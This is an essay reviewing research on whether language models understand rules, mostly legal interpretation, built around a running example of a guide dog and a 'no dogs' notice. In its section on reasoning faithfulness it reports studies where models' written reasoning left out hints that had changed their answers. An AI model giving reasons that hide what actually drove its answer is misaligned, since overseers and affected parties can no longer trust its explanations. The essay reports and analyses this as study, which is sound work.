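The second experiment tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, which are newer and mostly smaller models. The researchers varied the general instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. These changes altered the size of the effects of wording and purpose but never eliminated them. The shift away from wording in the new stories also reappeared in all four models.

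Nunes and colleagues averaged the ratings for each story and compared the models' averages with those of the original 115 people. The median correlation was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini. By then the new stories were online too, so these figures can't show agreement on unseen cases, and the researchers report no correlations for the first experiment. They also excluded runs in which a model failed an attention check or gave no usable answer, which left only about 61% of the possible ratings for Gemini 3 Flash.

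A correlation of 0.91 is also less impressive than it sounds. Half of the stories are easy, like Joe's and Steve's, and any system that gets those right will match much of the human pattern. Some human figures from a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and other colleagues allow a rough check. When people had to wait 15 seconds before answering, breaking a rule's wording raised the share who said "broken" by about 66 percentage points, and defeating its purpose raised it by about 24. If these effects simply add up, and nothing else varies, the answers of a program that checks only the wording would have a correlation with the human averages of

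0.66 / √(0.66² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.94.

A program that ignored purpose would turn away every guide dog and admit every monkey. It couldn't produce the separate effect of purpose, so that effect is better evidence than the correlation.

### Reminders about time

People in the 2023 experiment relied more on a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they had to wait. Nunes and colleagues gave models reminders of the same time limits. The models had to answer with a single number, so they did the same amount of computation regardless of the reminder. The reminder should therefore not change the answers of a system that had mastered the rule, while a system that had memorised the published results might copy the human pattern.

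The reminders did not affect two of the eight models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash reacted as people do. The other four matched people only partly or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, answered "broken" in 54% of the wording-only cases when told to hurry and in 70% when told to reflect. People's answers shift in the same direction, but the model's answers to the purpose-only cases hardly changed. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to reflect, the reverse of what people do.

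The researchers call these results mixed but say that, on the whole, they count against memorisation. That is fair for the models that departed from the human pattern. But if a waiter changed his mind about Derek because somebody mentioned a stopwatch, that would not show that he understood the notice. Two of the eight models passed by the researchers' own standard. When the researchers changed the instructions, the reaction to the reminders was much less stable than the effects of wording and purpose, at least in the newer models.

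A last experiment varied how much the models reasoned before answering. It added five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bringing the total to 13. Three showed no detectable change between low, medium and high reasoning effort. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of wording fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as effort rose, and GPT-OSS also moved somewhat towards purpose. The researchers take the general stability as a sign of fluency, since people who have mastered a concept don't usually have to work out how to apply it.

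They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It tended to rely on the wording, even in cases where only the purpose was at stake, and rarely mentioned what the rule was for. Yet purpose clearly affected the verdicts. If the reasoning shows the same pattern in a larger sample, the models were responding to purpose without giving it as a reason. That would matter a great deal to someone who thinks following a rule means acting for the reasons it provides.

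### From matching people to mastering a concept

Nunes and colleagues conclude that at least some of the models have genuine competence in applying rules. They base this on more than agreement with humans, which they consider neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. They write that a competent system should respond to the relevant differences between cases and ignore the irrelevant ones. By this standard, a model can apply a rule correctly even when hurried people misapply it.

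It also raises the question of how anyone knows which differences are relevant. On Schauer's view, the good behaviour of Derek's dog is irrelevant to whether he broke the rule, though it may be a reason to overlook it. A model that followed Schauer strictly would ignore purpose and so fail this test of mastery, even if it understood the notice as well as Schauer did. Purpose is treated as relevant mainly because most people treat it that way in experiments like these. Human judgments are therefore still the standard, although the researchers can reject some of them, such as those made in four seconds.

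Someone who holds Horwich's use-based account may be satisfied with that, since he ties understanding to using words as the community does. But the models mostly didn't reproduce the disagreement among people. In the first experiment, people's ratings of a given story had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the models. The researchers had tried to prevent this by adjusting each model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is.

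Low variation isn't a fault in a single judge, since one person asked about Derek 240 times would also keep giving much the same answer. It becomes a fault when a model stands in for the public, because a model that always answers "broken" doesn't show that a third of the public may think otherwise.

A simpler explanation of the results is also possible. The published stories describe the animals as "unruly", "well-trained" and "naughty", and the new ones use words such as "noisy" and "squawking". A system would show both effects in both sets if it checked whether there was a dog, checked whether the description sounded like a nuisance, and added the two results, even if it never connected the nuisance with the owner's reason for the rule. Testing a story about a guest with a screaming toddler would help distinguish these explanations, because the toddler is a nuisance but the owner was worried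 about pets. The experiments make it more likely that the models apply such rules correctly across a wider range of cases, but they provide weaker evidence about what guides the models.

### Judge Newsom's trampoline

American judges often interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, which is what it would mean to an ordinary speaker of English. To find that meaning, they usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. In two opinions in 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit suggested that they might also consult chatbots, and those opinions prompted much of the research that followed.

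*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes both cases. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, the question was whether a man's installation of an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. The court decided the case without settling what the word meant. In a separate opinion, Judge Newsom reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had both said that it was. He proposed only that judges should consider whether such answers might help.

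A few months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording of the answers varied, but he found they shared the idea that physically restraining someone requires tangible force. This agreed with what he had found in dictionaries.

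His main argument was that the models learn from an enormous amount of text by all sorts of people, and so can predict how people ordinarily use words. This is close to the use-based account of meaning. The argument assumes that a model gives a stable answer and that the answer reflects how ordinary speakers understand the word. Researchers can test both assumptions.

### Nine ways to ask whether John is covered

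*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions with 138 stories about insurance claims. More than 1,300 people had already judged whether the policy covered the person in the story, with about 30 judgments per story. The study put each story to 15 models in nine forms. Some forms asked whether the person is covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the person is not covered, or whether the model agrees or disagrees that the person is covered. Others offered the two answers as options A and B, in both orders.

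A model that understood the policy would give the same verdict every time. This happened in nine of 2,070 model-story pairs, about as many as coin tosses would produce. One version of Llama answered the plain yes-or-no question with "not covered" for all 138 stories, and two others answered "covered" for all of them.

The total makes the best model look worse than it was. Being right in all nine forms is a hard test, and one form asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which many people would have to read twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 stories. Random guessing would do so for about 25. But a lawyer could still often change GPT-4's verdict by trying a few more forms of the question, and need only show the court the one that worked.

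GPT-4 also came closest to people's judgments. In the plain yes-or-no form, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each claim was covered. This is a correlation of about 0.77, close to the lowest figure in the second experiment on wording and purpose. With the best possible cut-off, which nobody could have set without knowing the human answers, the probabilities would have predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

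One of GPT-4's mistakes involves a sculptor, Belinda, who fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source, and GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her. Only 17% of people agreed, presumably because paint isn't water. The model's answer has some basis, since such policies exist to cover accidents like a burst tub. Fuller might have had some sympathy with it, but the question was how ordinary speakers would understand the words.

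These results seem to conflict with those of Nunes and colleagues, who found models fairly robust. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Purushothama and colleagues concentrated on models with little training beyond text prediction and following instructions, because Newsom's argument was about the amount of text. They didn't test models that reason before answering. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested three models, all more advanced, on legal questions worded as an expert, a calm member of the public or a distressed one might ask them. The effect of the wording depended on the model, and for at least one there was almost none.

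The two studies also measured different things. Nunes and colleagues measured averages over many runs, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change. An average is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a model takes purpose into account. But Derek gets only one verdict, and he doesn't want it to depend on whether the waiter typed "yes or no" or "no or yes".

### A stable answer to the wrong question

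Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated some of the published experiments. When they put Newsom's two questions about landscaping to ChatGPT-3.5, the answer was that installing a trampoline was not typically landscaping. They traced the difference from Newsom's result to chance variations in the wording of the model's first answer, which defined landscaping. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as to exclude it. If the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude it.

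They also returned to an example from *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman that Newsom had cited. Under a prenuptial agreement, the length of a marriage was counted up to the date when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman had found that an OpenAI model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. A later version of the model made "first" more than twice as likely as "second". When it phrased its answer as "the date of the … filing" rather than "the … filing", "second" became five times as likely as "first". When the researchers offered the two dates as options, its answer was whichever was listed first.

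It would be unfair to expect certainty about a clause that two people went to court over. If competent readers are evenly divided, a good model might choose either answer, but it should give the two similar probabilities. The original model was more than a hundred times as confident in "second" as in "first". OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, so nobody can repeat the measurement. The models in these tests are now old, and their error rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

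The second half of the argument doesn't depend on the age of the models. Grimmelman and colleagues point out that a method can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. A large, careful survey that asked people who eat breakfast cereal for the temperature of the sun would give a stable figure, but it would measure only what those people believe. Similarly, a model that always classifies the trampoline as landscaping uses the word consistently, but only a comparison with people can show whether they use it the same way. Purushothama and colleagues suggest that they might not, because a model may draw more on what people write about words, in dictionaries and online arguments, than on how people use them.

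Grimmelmann and colleagues also think that a court's answer needs legal reasoning behind it, even if it matches ordinary speech. Their objection would still apply if a chatbot agreed with the public every time.

### Reasonable amounts

The owner could avoid some of these problems by changing his notice to "Please keep animals under reasonable control". Derek would be welcome and Bill would have to leave. But the waiter would now have to decide how much barking is reasonable. Lawyers call such a requirement a standard, in contrast to a rule such as "no dogs", because applying it takes more judgment.

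Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and 26 language models for the reasonable amount of 25 things that might matter in court, such as hours of notice before a landlord enters a tenant's home. They recruited 500 people, but asked about half of them for the ideal amount instead. Each model answered each question 20 times.

The models' answers usually fell within the human range, but their distribution differed detectably from people's on 23 of the 25 questions. On 20, the spread was different, and the models usually varied less. Nearly all the models gave the landlord 24 hours. Patel and colleagues say the models treated a standard as if it were a rule. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions with larger or more sensitive differences.

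| What is a reasonable … | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| length for a police traffic stop? | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| wait before a criminal trial? | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| time to detain an immigrant before removal? | 10 days | 90 days |
| share of a carmaker's profits to spend on extra safety features? | 15% | 5% |
| period to stop a former employee working for a competitor? | 6 months | 12 months |

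Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may lean towards governments and companies, though they didn't design their questions to test this. They also found the models' answers slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates. Their overall view is favourable, and they say that no median is wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with the medians of 10 days and 90 days.

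A simpler explanation for that gap may be that the models remembered a legal rule while people said what seemed fair to them. American immigration law sets a period of 90 days for removing someone after a final order, and generally requires the government to detain them during it. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the models' training data contained answers to such questions, but it probably contained something very similar for these two. Both groups were told to imagine that they were making the judgment for a legal purpose, so the models' answer is at least a defensible reading of the question.

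In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel compared models with people on questions about negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced the direction of people's judgments, even where these departed from legal doctrine. For instance, both gave social norms more weight than economic considerations when judging whether someone had been careless. But the models often overstated or understated the size of an effect. Such a system might count good behaviour in a guide dog's favour, as the public does, but weight it so differently that it reached the opposite verdict on Derek.

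## Legal interpretation: precedent, consistency and reasons

Suppose the judge in Derek's lawsuit decides that he didn't break the rule, and most lawyers agree. If the restaurant learned that she had decided by tossing a coin, it would still have good grounds for an appeal. Lawyers expect a judge to treat like cases alike, fit her decision to earlier ones and to the rest of the law, read the text by accepted methods, give reasons that support the result, and accept correction by a higher court.

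Meeting one of these demands may be evidence that the judge understands the rule, or it may be part of what entitles her to decide for other people. A retired law professor may understand the notice better than she does, but he can't order the restaurant to compensate Derek. A judge who has misread the notice can still decide the case, and her decision stands until a higher court reverses it.

### Treating the next guide dog the same way

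A week after Derek's visit, a waiter turns away another blind guest with an equally well-trained dog, and she sues too. If the same judge rules against her and can't point to any difference between the cases, the judge has wronged either a guest or the restaurant, whichever reading of the notice is right. Treating like cases alike is therefore a condition of legitimate authority.

Inconsistency is also evidence that a system doesn't understand a rule, because a system that gives opposite verdicts on the same facts can't be applying a single rule reliably. Consistency is much weaker evidence of understanding, since the program that searches for the word "dog" is perfectly consistent too.

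A model's answers can also be consistent with each other but differ from those of every other model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 always recommended breaking the contract, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about this question, so the difference doesn't show that either model misunderstood contract law. But if two courts relied on these models for a disputed point of law, the result could depend on which model each court used. Human judges also disagree, and appeal courts exist partly to make their rulings consistent.

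### Fitting the decision to the rest of the law

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should do more than repeat earlier results. In his 1986 book *Law's Empire*, he compared them to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. Each novelist has to read the earlier chapters as parts of one story and continue it as well as possible. A judge should look for principles that fit the earlier decisions and, if more than one set fits well enough, choose the set that shows the law in its best moral light. Dworkin called this ideal "integrity".

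Suppose courts have decided two disputes about notices like the owner's. They let a police officer keep her dog with her but ruled against a man with a quiet old spaniel. The notice's wording explains only the spaniel decision, and its purpose explains only the police dog decision, since neither dog bothered anyone. "No dogs, except working dogs" explains both decisions, but so does "no dogs, except police dogs". The two rules give different results for Derek, and the earlier decisions can't settle which is right, just as sums below 57 can't distinguish addition from quaddition.

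Dworkin would ask which principle better justifies the decisions. If the police dog was allowed in because its handler needed it for something important, Derek has at least as good a claim, and the judge should find for him even though no earlier court has considered a guide dog.

Integrity also excludes some consistent rules. Dworkin objected to what he called checkerboard laws, which settle a moral dispute by treating people differently on arbitrary grounds. For example, a restaurant could admit guide dogs only on even dates. A system could apply that rule with 100% accuracy, but no principle explains why Derek may eat there on the 12th and not on the 13th.

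A system that found a good principle in past decisions and extended it to a new kind of case would do much of what Hills requires for understanding why something is so, so success would be strong evidence of understanding. Requiring such success seems too demanding, because a waiter can understand the notice without knowing what any court has said about spaniels. Dworkin thought of integrity mainly as something a community owes its members when it uses force against them. He believed that a state that respects integrity has a better claim to be obeyed.

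Integrity, in Dworkin's sense, is difficult to test. He thought that hard cases usually have a right answer, but he didn't claim that anyone could prove it to a person with different moral views. To write an answer key, an examiner first has to decide which principle is best, and a system that disagrees with her may have found a better one.

### Judges, students and models

Researchers can more easily test whether precedent affects a decision at all. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal from an international tribunal. They varied across judges whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic, a legally irrelevant factor.

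Law professors predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

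In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o. Like the students, it was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, and the researchers had little success prompting it to behave more like a judge. They call it a formalist, meaning it decides by the legal rules alone. GPT-4o might have read about the judges' results, which had been public for years, but it didn't copy them, since it behaved differently from the judges.

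A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The participant acts as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and decides whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs a claim about a car accident. The answer depends on a fixed rule in some versions and a more flexible standard in others. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had found at best weak evidence that the law influenced 61 federal judges, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time.

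| Case | Who decided it | Did the law affect the decisions? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | Not detectably | Yes |
| War crimes appeal | 91 law students | Yes | No |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Yes | No |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| Car accident | GPT-5 | Yes, always | No |

GPT-5 looks like the better interpreter on these figures, but *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error. It acknowledges that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her. Discretion can't explain the mistakes judges also made under the fixed rule. A more ordinary explanation is that federal judges usually have clerks to research technical questions like this one.

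Posner doubts that following the law so closely makes a better judge. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran say that whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old questions in the philosophy of law.

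The comparison with students is a weak objection by itself, because students may have handled this precedent correctly despite lacking experience and authority. A judge who lets a likeable war criminal off more lightly than an unlikeable one treats like cases differently, and experience doesn't justify that. Experience might teach a judge when applying a rule strictly would defeat its purpose, but the war crimes case wasn't designed to test this. In Derek's case, he needs his dog and it disturbs nobody. These facts make people sympathise with him, but they also bear on the rule's purpose, so a system trained to ignore sympathy might learn to ignore them too.

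The contrast between models and judges is also less certain than it sounds. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions of the war crimes case. The larger experiment found no effect of sympathy.

More recent models aren't always so rigid. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries for *JusticeAxis*. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one based on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers checked which of the three each model's outcome most resembled. On 128 test cases, GPT-5.6's outcome was closest to the court's decision in 94%, and seven of the eight misses were closest to the rigid decision.

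The other commercial models showed the same tendency. Together, the four missed the court's decision 53 times, 39 of them on the rigid side. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, missed 185 times, and 125 of those misses were closer to the decision with unsupported grounds. So the best models don't miss often, but their misses still lean towards formalism.

The measure compares only the type of decision and the length of the sentence, so a model could match the court for a reason the court would have rejected. The models also received the relevant statutes and comparable precedents, which a judge would normally have to find. Because the cases were public, a model might have recognised some of them even though the researchers had changed the names.

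### When a precedent stops counting

A judge who relies on an earlier decision needs to know whether a later court has overruled it, which means declaring that courts should no longer follow it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that overruled earlier cases and asked the models to name those cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% of the 236 questions right, and GPT-5 got 71%. A model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit.

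Some mistakes were stranger. For example, when the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite which case a 1914 decision had overruled, it named a case that wasn't decided until 1925.

The researchers also named both cases and asked the models whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes, and the models could answer "unknown".

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "Unknown" | Correct when it gave an answer |
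|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 | 95% |

GPT-5 has much higher accuracy, but a lawyer about to cite a case might prefer Gemini. She can look the case up if Gemini's answer is "unknown", but she may rely on an overruled case in court if GPT-5 labels it as not overruled.

Both models scored 100% on the reversed question, which asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. Zhang and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the models rely on shallow logical heuristics instead of deep legal comprehension. But a lawyer would also answer the reversed question from the dates, since no court can overrule a decision that hasn't been made yet, so the question doesn't test whether anyone has read the case. The answer is also always "true" in the original version and "false" in the reversed one, so a model that tends to say "false"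 will do well only on the reversed version. The test would have been better if it had included later cases that criticised an earlier decision without overruling it.

The overall scores also combine very different results for different periods. GPT-5 identified what had been overruled in 82% of the pairs from 1954 onwards, but in only 35% of those before 1882. The early group has just 17 pairs, of which GPT-5 got six right. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower early score to the unfamiliar language and citations of older opinions. GPT-5 may also have remembered some of the famous modern cases from its training, in which case its score for the later period overstates how well it reads.

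In this test, the models at least had the decision that changed the law, but a model working from memory may not know that the law has changed. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) attributes o3's worst grade in a set of law exams, in administrative law, to the Supreme Court's overruling of *Chevron* after o3's training data ended. For forty years, *Chevron* had required American courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

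The model had missed a later change in the law, but it may have understood *Chevron* perfectly well. A court that used o3 without giving it current sources would still wrong the parties, who are entitled to a decision under current law. Using precedent correctly is good evidence of understanding, but a model that uses an outdated precedent may only lack current information.

### Canons of interpretation

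Judges also use canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Under one canon, general words have their general meaning, so a guide dog counts as a dog. Under another, a court shouldn't add what the text leaves out, so Bill can keep his monkey. But American courts may depart from the text to avoid a result that no reasonable person could endorse, and Derek's lawyer could argue that turning him away is such a result. In 1950, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn claimed that almost every canon has an opposite that a judge can use instead.

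Citing a canon is weak evidence that someone understands a particular rule, because a clever lawyer can usually find a canon to support either side. Canons do more for the legitimacy of court decisions, because when judges use methods that everyone knows, people can roughly predict how a court will interpret a text, and the losing side can argue that the judge used the wrong method.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether canons could make language models agree. AI developers sometimes train models on written rules, using another model to judge which responses comply. The study adapted 56 such rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude and asked five models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations.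 For the requirement that a response "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in more than 85%.

He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters say that a response complies and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

With five interpreters, *H* is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

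They then chose the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. In each condition, all the models got the same instruction for interpreting the rule. One instruction was to read it narrowly, one was to read it broadly, and ten came from more specific canons. Disagreement was highest, or nearly highest, when the models got no instruction, but how much an instruction helped depended on the rule. Many of the canons reduced disagreement about whether a response made unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

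Allowing fewer interpretations can increase entropy, although the researchers say it can't. Suppose Derek breaks the rule under ten of twelve readings of the notice and not under the other two, which gives an entropy of 0.65. If courts then permit only two readings, one from each side, the entropy rises to 1. Canons reduce disagreement only if the readings they leave mostly agree.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite unclear rules until 12 simulated interpreters disagreed less, and they report that this significantly improved consistency too. The restaurant owner could rewrite his notice the same way. Interpreters would be nearly unanimous about Derek under either "No dogs, including guide dogs" or "No dogs, except guide dogs", so entropy can't show which notice the owner should choose. When a legislature or government agency clarifies a law, it usually leaves a record of its reasons,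 and a court may review the result. He and colleagues point out that AI developers' rules have no comparable protections.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they have understood a rule, since they may share a mistake. The five models in this experiment came from three companies, and all five tended to prefer broad readings. Posner and Saran found formalism instead, possibly because a precedent about war crimes gives a model something definite to follow, while "humanity's benefit" could cover almost anything.

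### Writing the judgment

Most courts require judges to explain their decisions. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, tests whether future members can both choose the right answer and justify a decision. Its exam has 50 multiple-choice questions with three options each, and a written part in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment.

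Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on an exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The researchers used five earlier exams to develop a system that searched for relevant legal texts and passed them to the models. The models then took the 2025 exam under the same conditions as the human candidates, and the official committee marked their judgments. All the models got satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. Their written answers contained invented material, citations of the wrong provisions and poor arguments.

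The multiple-choice questions were a cleaner held-out test than most, because the exam was new. Yet the scores didn't predict how well the models would write a judgment. Karp and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but drafted legal documents badly.

Some of these failures matter more for legitimacy than for understanding. If a judgment cites the wrong article, the losing party can't check whether the law requires the result. A lawyer working from memory might make the same mistake about a law she understands well, although faulty memory is a poor excuse for a system that can look up the text. Bad arguments are stronger evidence of a lack of understanding, since Hills associates understanding with abilities that include following and giving explanations.

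The researchers also tried using language models as examiners, but the models' marks often differed from the committee's. That makes reasoning harder to test on a large scale than verdicts, which can be compared with an answer key in seconds. Judgments have to be marked by somebody who can tell whether an argument is good or merely fluent.

The models in the Polish exam date from 2025, and more recent ones may well write better judgments. In the American law school exams described on TaxProf Blog, GPT-5.5 got seven grades in the A range and a B+. Answering these exams is different from writing a judgment in Polish procurement law, but the grades make it unsafe to assume that language models write badly about law in general. However, according to TaxProf Blog, GPT-5.5 did no better overall than o3 had a year earlier.

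### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model might write a well-reasoned judgment and still have reached its verdict in some other way. Posner said in his lecture that it isn't clear that a model's stated reasons are the motivations for its decisions. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides this into two conditions: the reasoning must determine the answer (sufficiency), and the model must use the reasoning (necessity). Suppose the restaurant system writes that a guide dog is a dog and that the notice bans all dogs, then answers "broken". The reasoning is sufficient for the answer. But if researchers replace the reasoning with an argument for letting Derek in and the system still answers "broken", it probably got its answer directly from the description of the visit. Qwen3-32B's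 addition records failed even sufficiency, because the steps it wrote usually implied a different sum from the one it gave.

One way to measure necessity is to calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the question and in the reasoning. The more the answer depends on the reasoning, the more likely the model used it. This measure doesn't require an expert to judge the reasoning, so researchers can apply it to many kinds of task.

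A simpler method is to ask a question with and without a hint at the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that reasoning models often left out hints that had affected their answers. In the restaurant case, an examiner could add a sentence saying that a regular customer thinks Derek should have been allowed in. If the system then changes its verdict and explains the change entirely by the meaning of "dog", its explanation omits the influence of the added sentence.

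*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one later study found reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the study tested only one kind of hint. In another study it describes, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, and the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

If that pattern holds for legal questions, it is a problem for anyone who judges a system by its results, because a system that gets the right answer from a hint and never mentions it will still give a correct verdict and a respectable explanation. The 2% doesn't mean that every other explanation was false, since a model may sometimes leave out a helpful hint because it would have solved the puzzle anyway. But it does suggest that no single faithfulness score for a model will apply to every kind of influence.

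Judges may do the same thing. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character, which had strongly affected their decisions. They discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on those decisions, along with other legal and policy considerations. The experiment closely resembles a hint experiment, with the defendant's character as the hint. If hidden influences disqualify a model, they seem to disqualify those judges too.

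This is a fair reply to anyone who holds models to a standard that people don't meet, but it doesn't make the models' reasons more reliable. Posner observes that models learn from published opinions, which give what he calls the official story of how judges decide. If that story is partly false, a model may learn to write convincing legal reasons without learning what usually leads judges to their decisions.

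Each judge in the experiment saw only one version of the case, so nobody can tell which of them would have decided differently if the defendant had been less likeable. Unlike a judge, a model can start afresh each time, so an examiner can give it both versions a thousand times. She can then find out whether the defendant's character affects the model's decisions, and perhaps have the developers correct any such effect.

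How much unfaithful reasons matter depends on what they are supposed to show. An appeal court normally looks at whether the reasons support the decision, and seldom asks what else influenced the judge. A judgment can therefore be legitimate even if the judge reached the conclusion first and found the arguments later. However, a hidden influence will eventually lead her to treat like cases differently.

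Whether someone is following a rule depends on their real reason for acting. A judge who upholds a conviction because she dislikes the defendant is not following the precedent she cites, even if it requires that result. She may still understand the precedent well, since she can explain exactly how it supports her decision. The same could be true of a model. Its written reasons can show that it is able to construct a legal argument, which counts towards understanding on a performance-based account, without showing that the rule guided its verdict.

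### Answering for the decision

If Derek loses, he can appeal, and a higher court can correct the judge's reading of the notice. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that language models usually lack this kind of safeguard. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about the meaning. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book.

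Courts and other institutions also settle on one meaning, but usually by a recognisable procedure, with an identifiable author and reasons that people can trace, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that a single model may answer the same question for very many people, so its reading can spread much further than one judge's.

The ability to respond to a challenge is evidence of understanding, especially on Brandom's view. But an appeal also needs someone with the power to reverse the decision, and nothing inside the system can provide that. If the restaurant let guests appeal to a manager who watches the recording and overrules the system when it is wrong, they would have a remedy even if the system were only the program that searches for "dog". Derek would have no remedy if the restaurant treated the system's first answer as final, even if the system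 understood the notice perfectly.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, think that better models wouldn't solve the problem. They argue that even if a model matched ordinary people's understanding of legal words very closely, a judge who asked it whether a pushchair is a "vehicle" would still have to decide how to frame the question and how much weight to give the answer. They hold that applying a legal term is partly a decision about what the law should do, which a survey of usage can't settle. They also deny that following majority usage would be democratic, because the people whose writing is in a model's training data, unlike legislators, weren't elected.

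Dictionary writers are also unelected, and judges have long used dictionaries. Under Newsom's proposal, a model would be one more source, and the judge would still be responsible for the decision. Pruss and Allen would reply that dictionaries also leave judges plenty of room to choose the meaning they prefer. Their argument is stronger against letting a model decide cases than against letting a judge consult one.

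Posner accepts that some cases could go either way. For those, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If two readings of the notice are equally good, understanding it more deeply won't help a model choose better than a judge. The restaurant and Derek would still want to know who chose between the readings and where to appeal.
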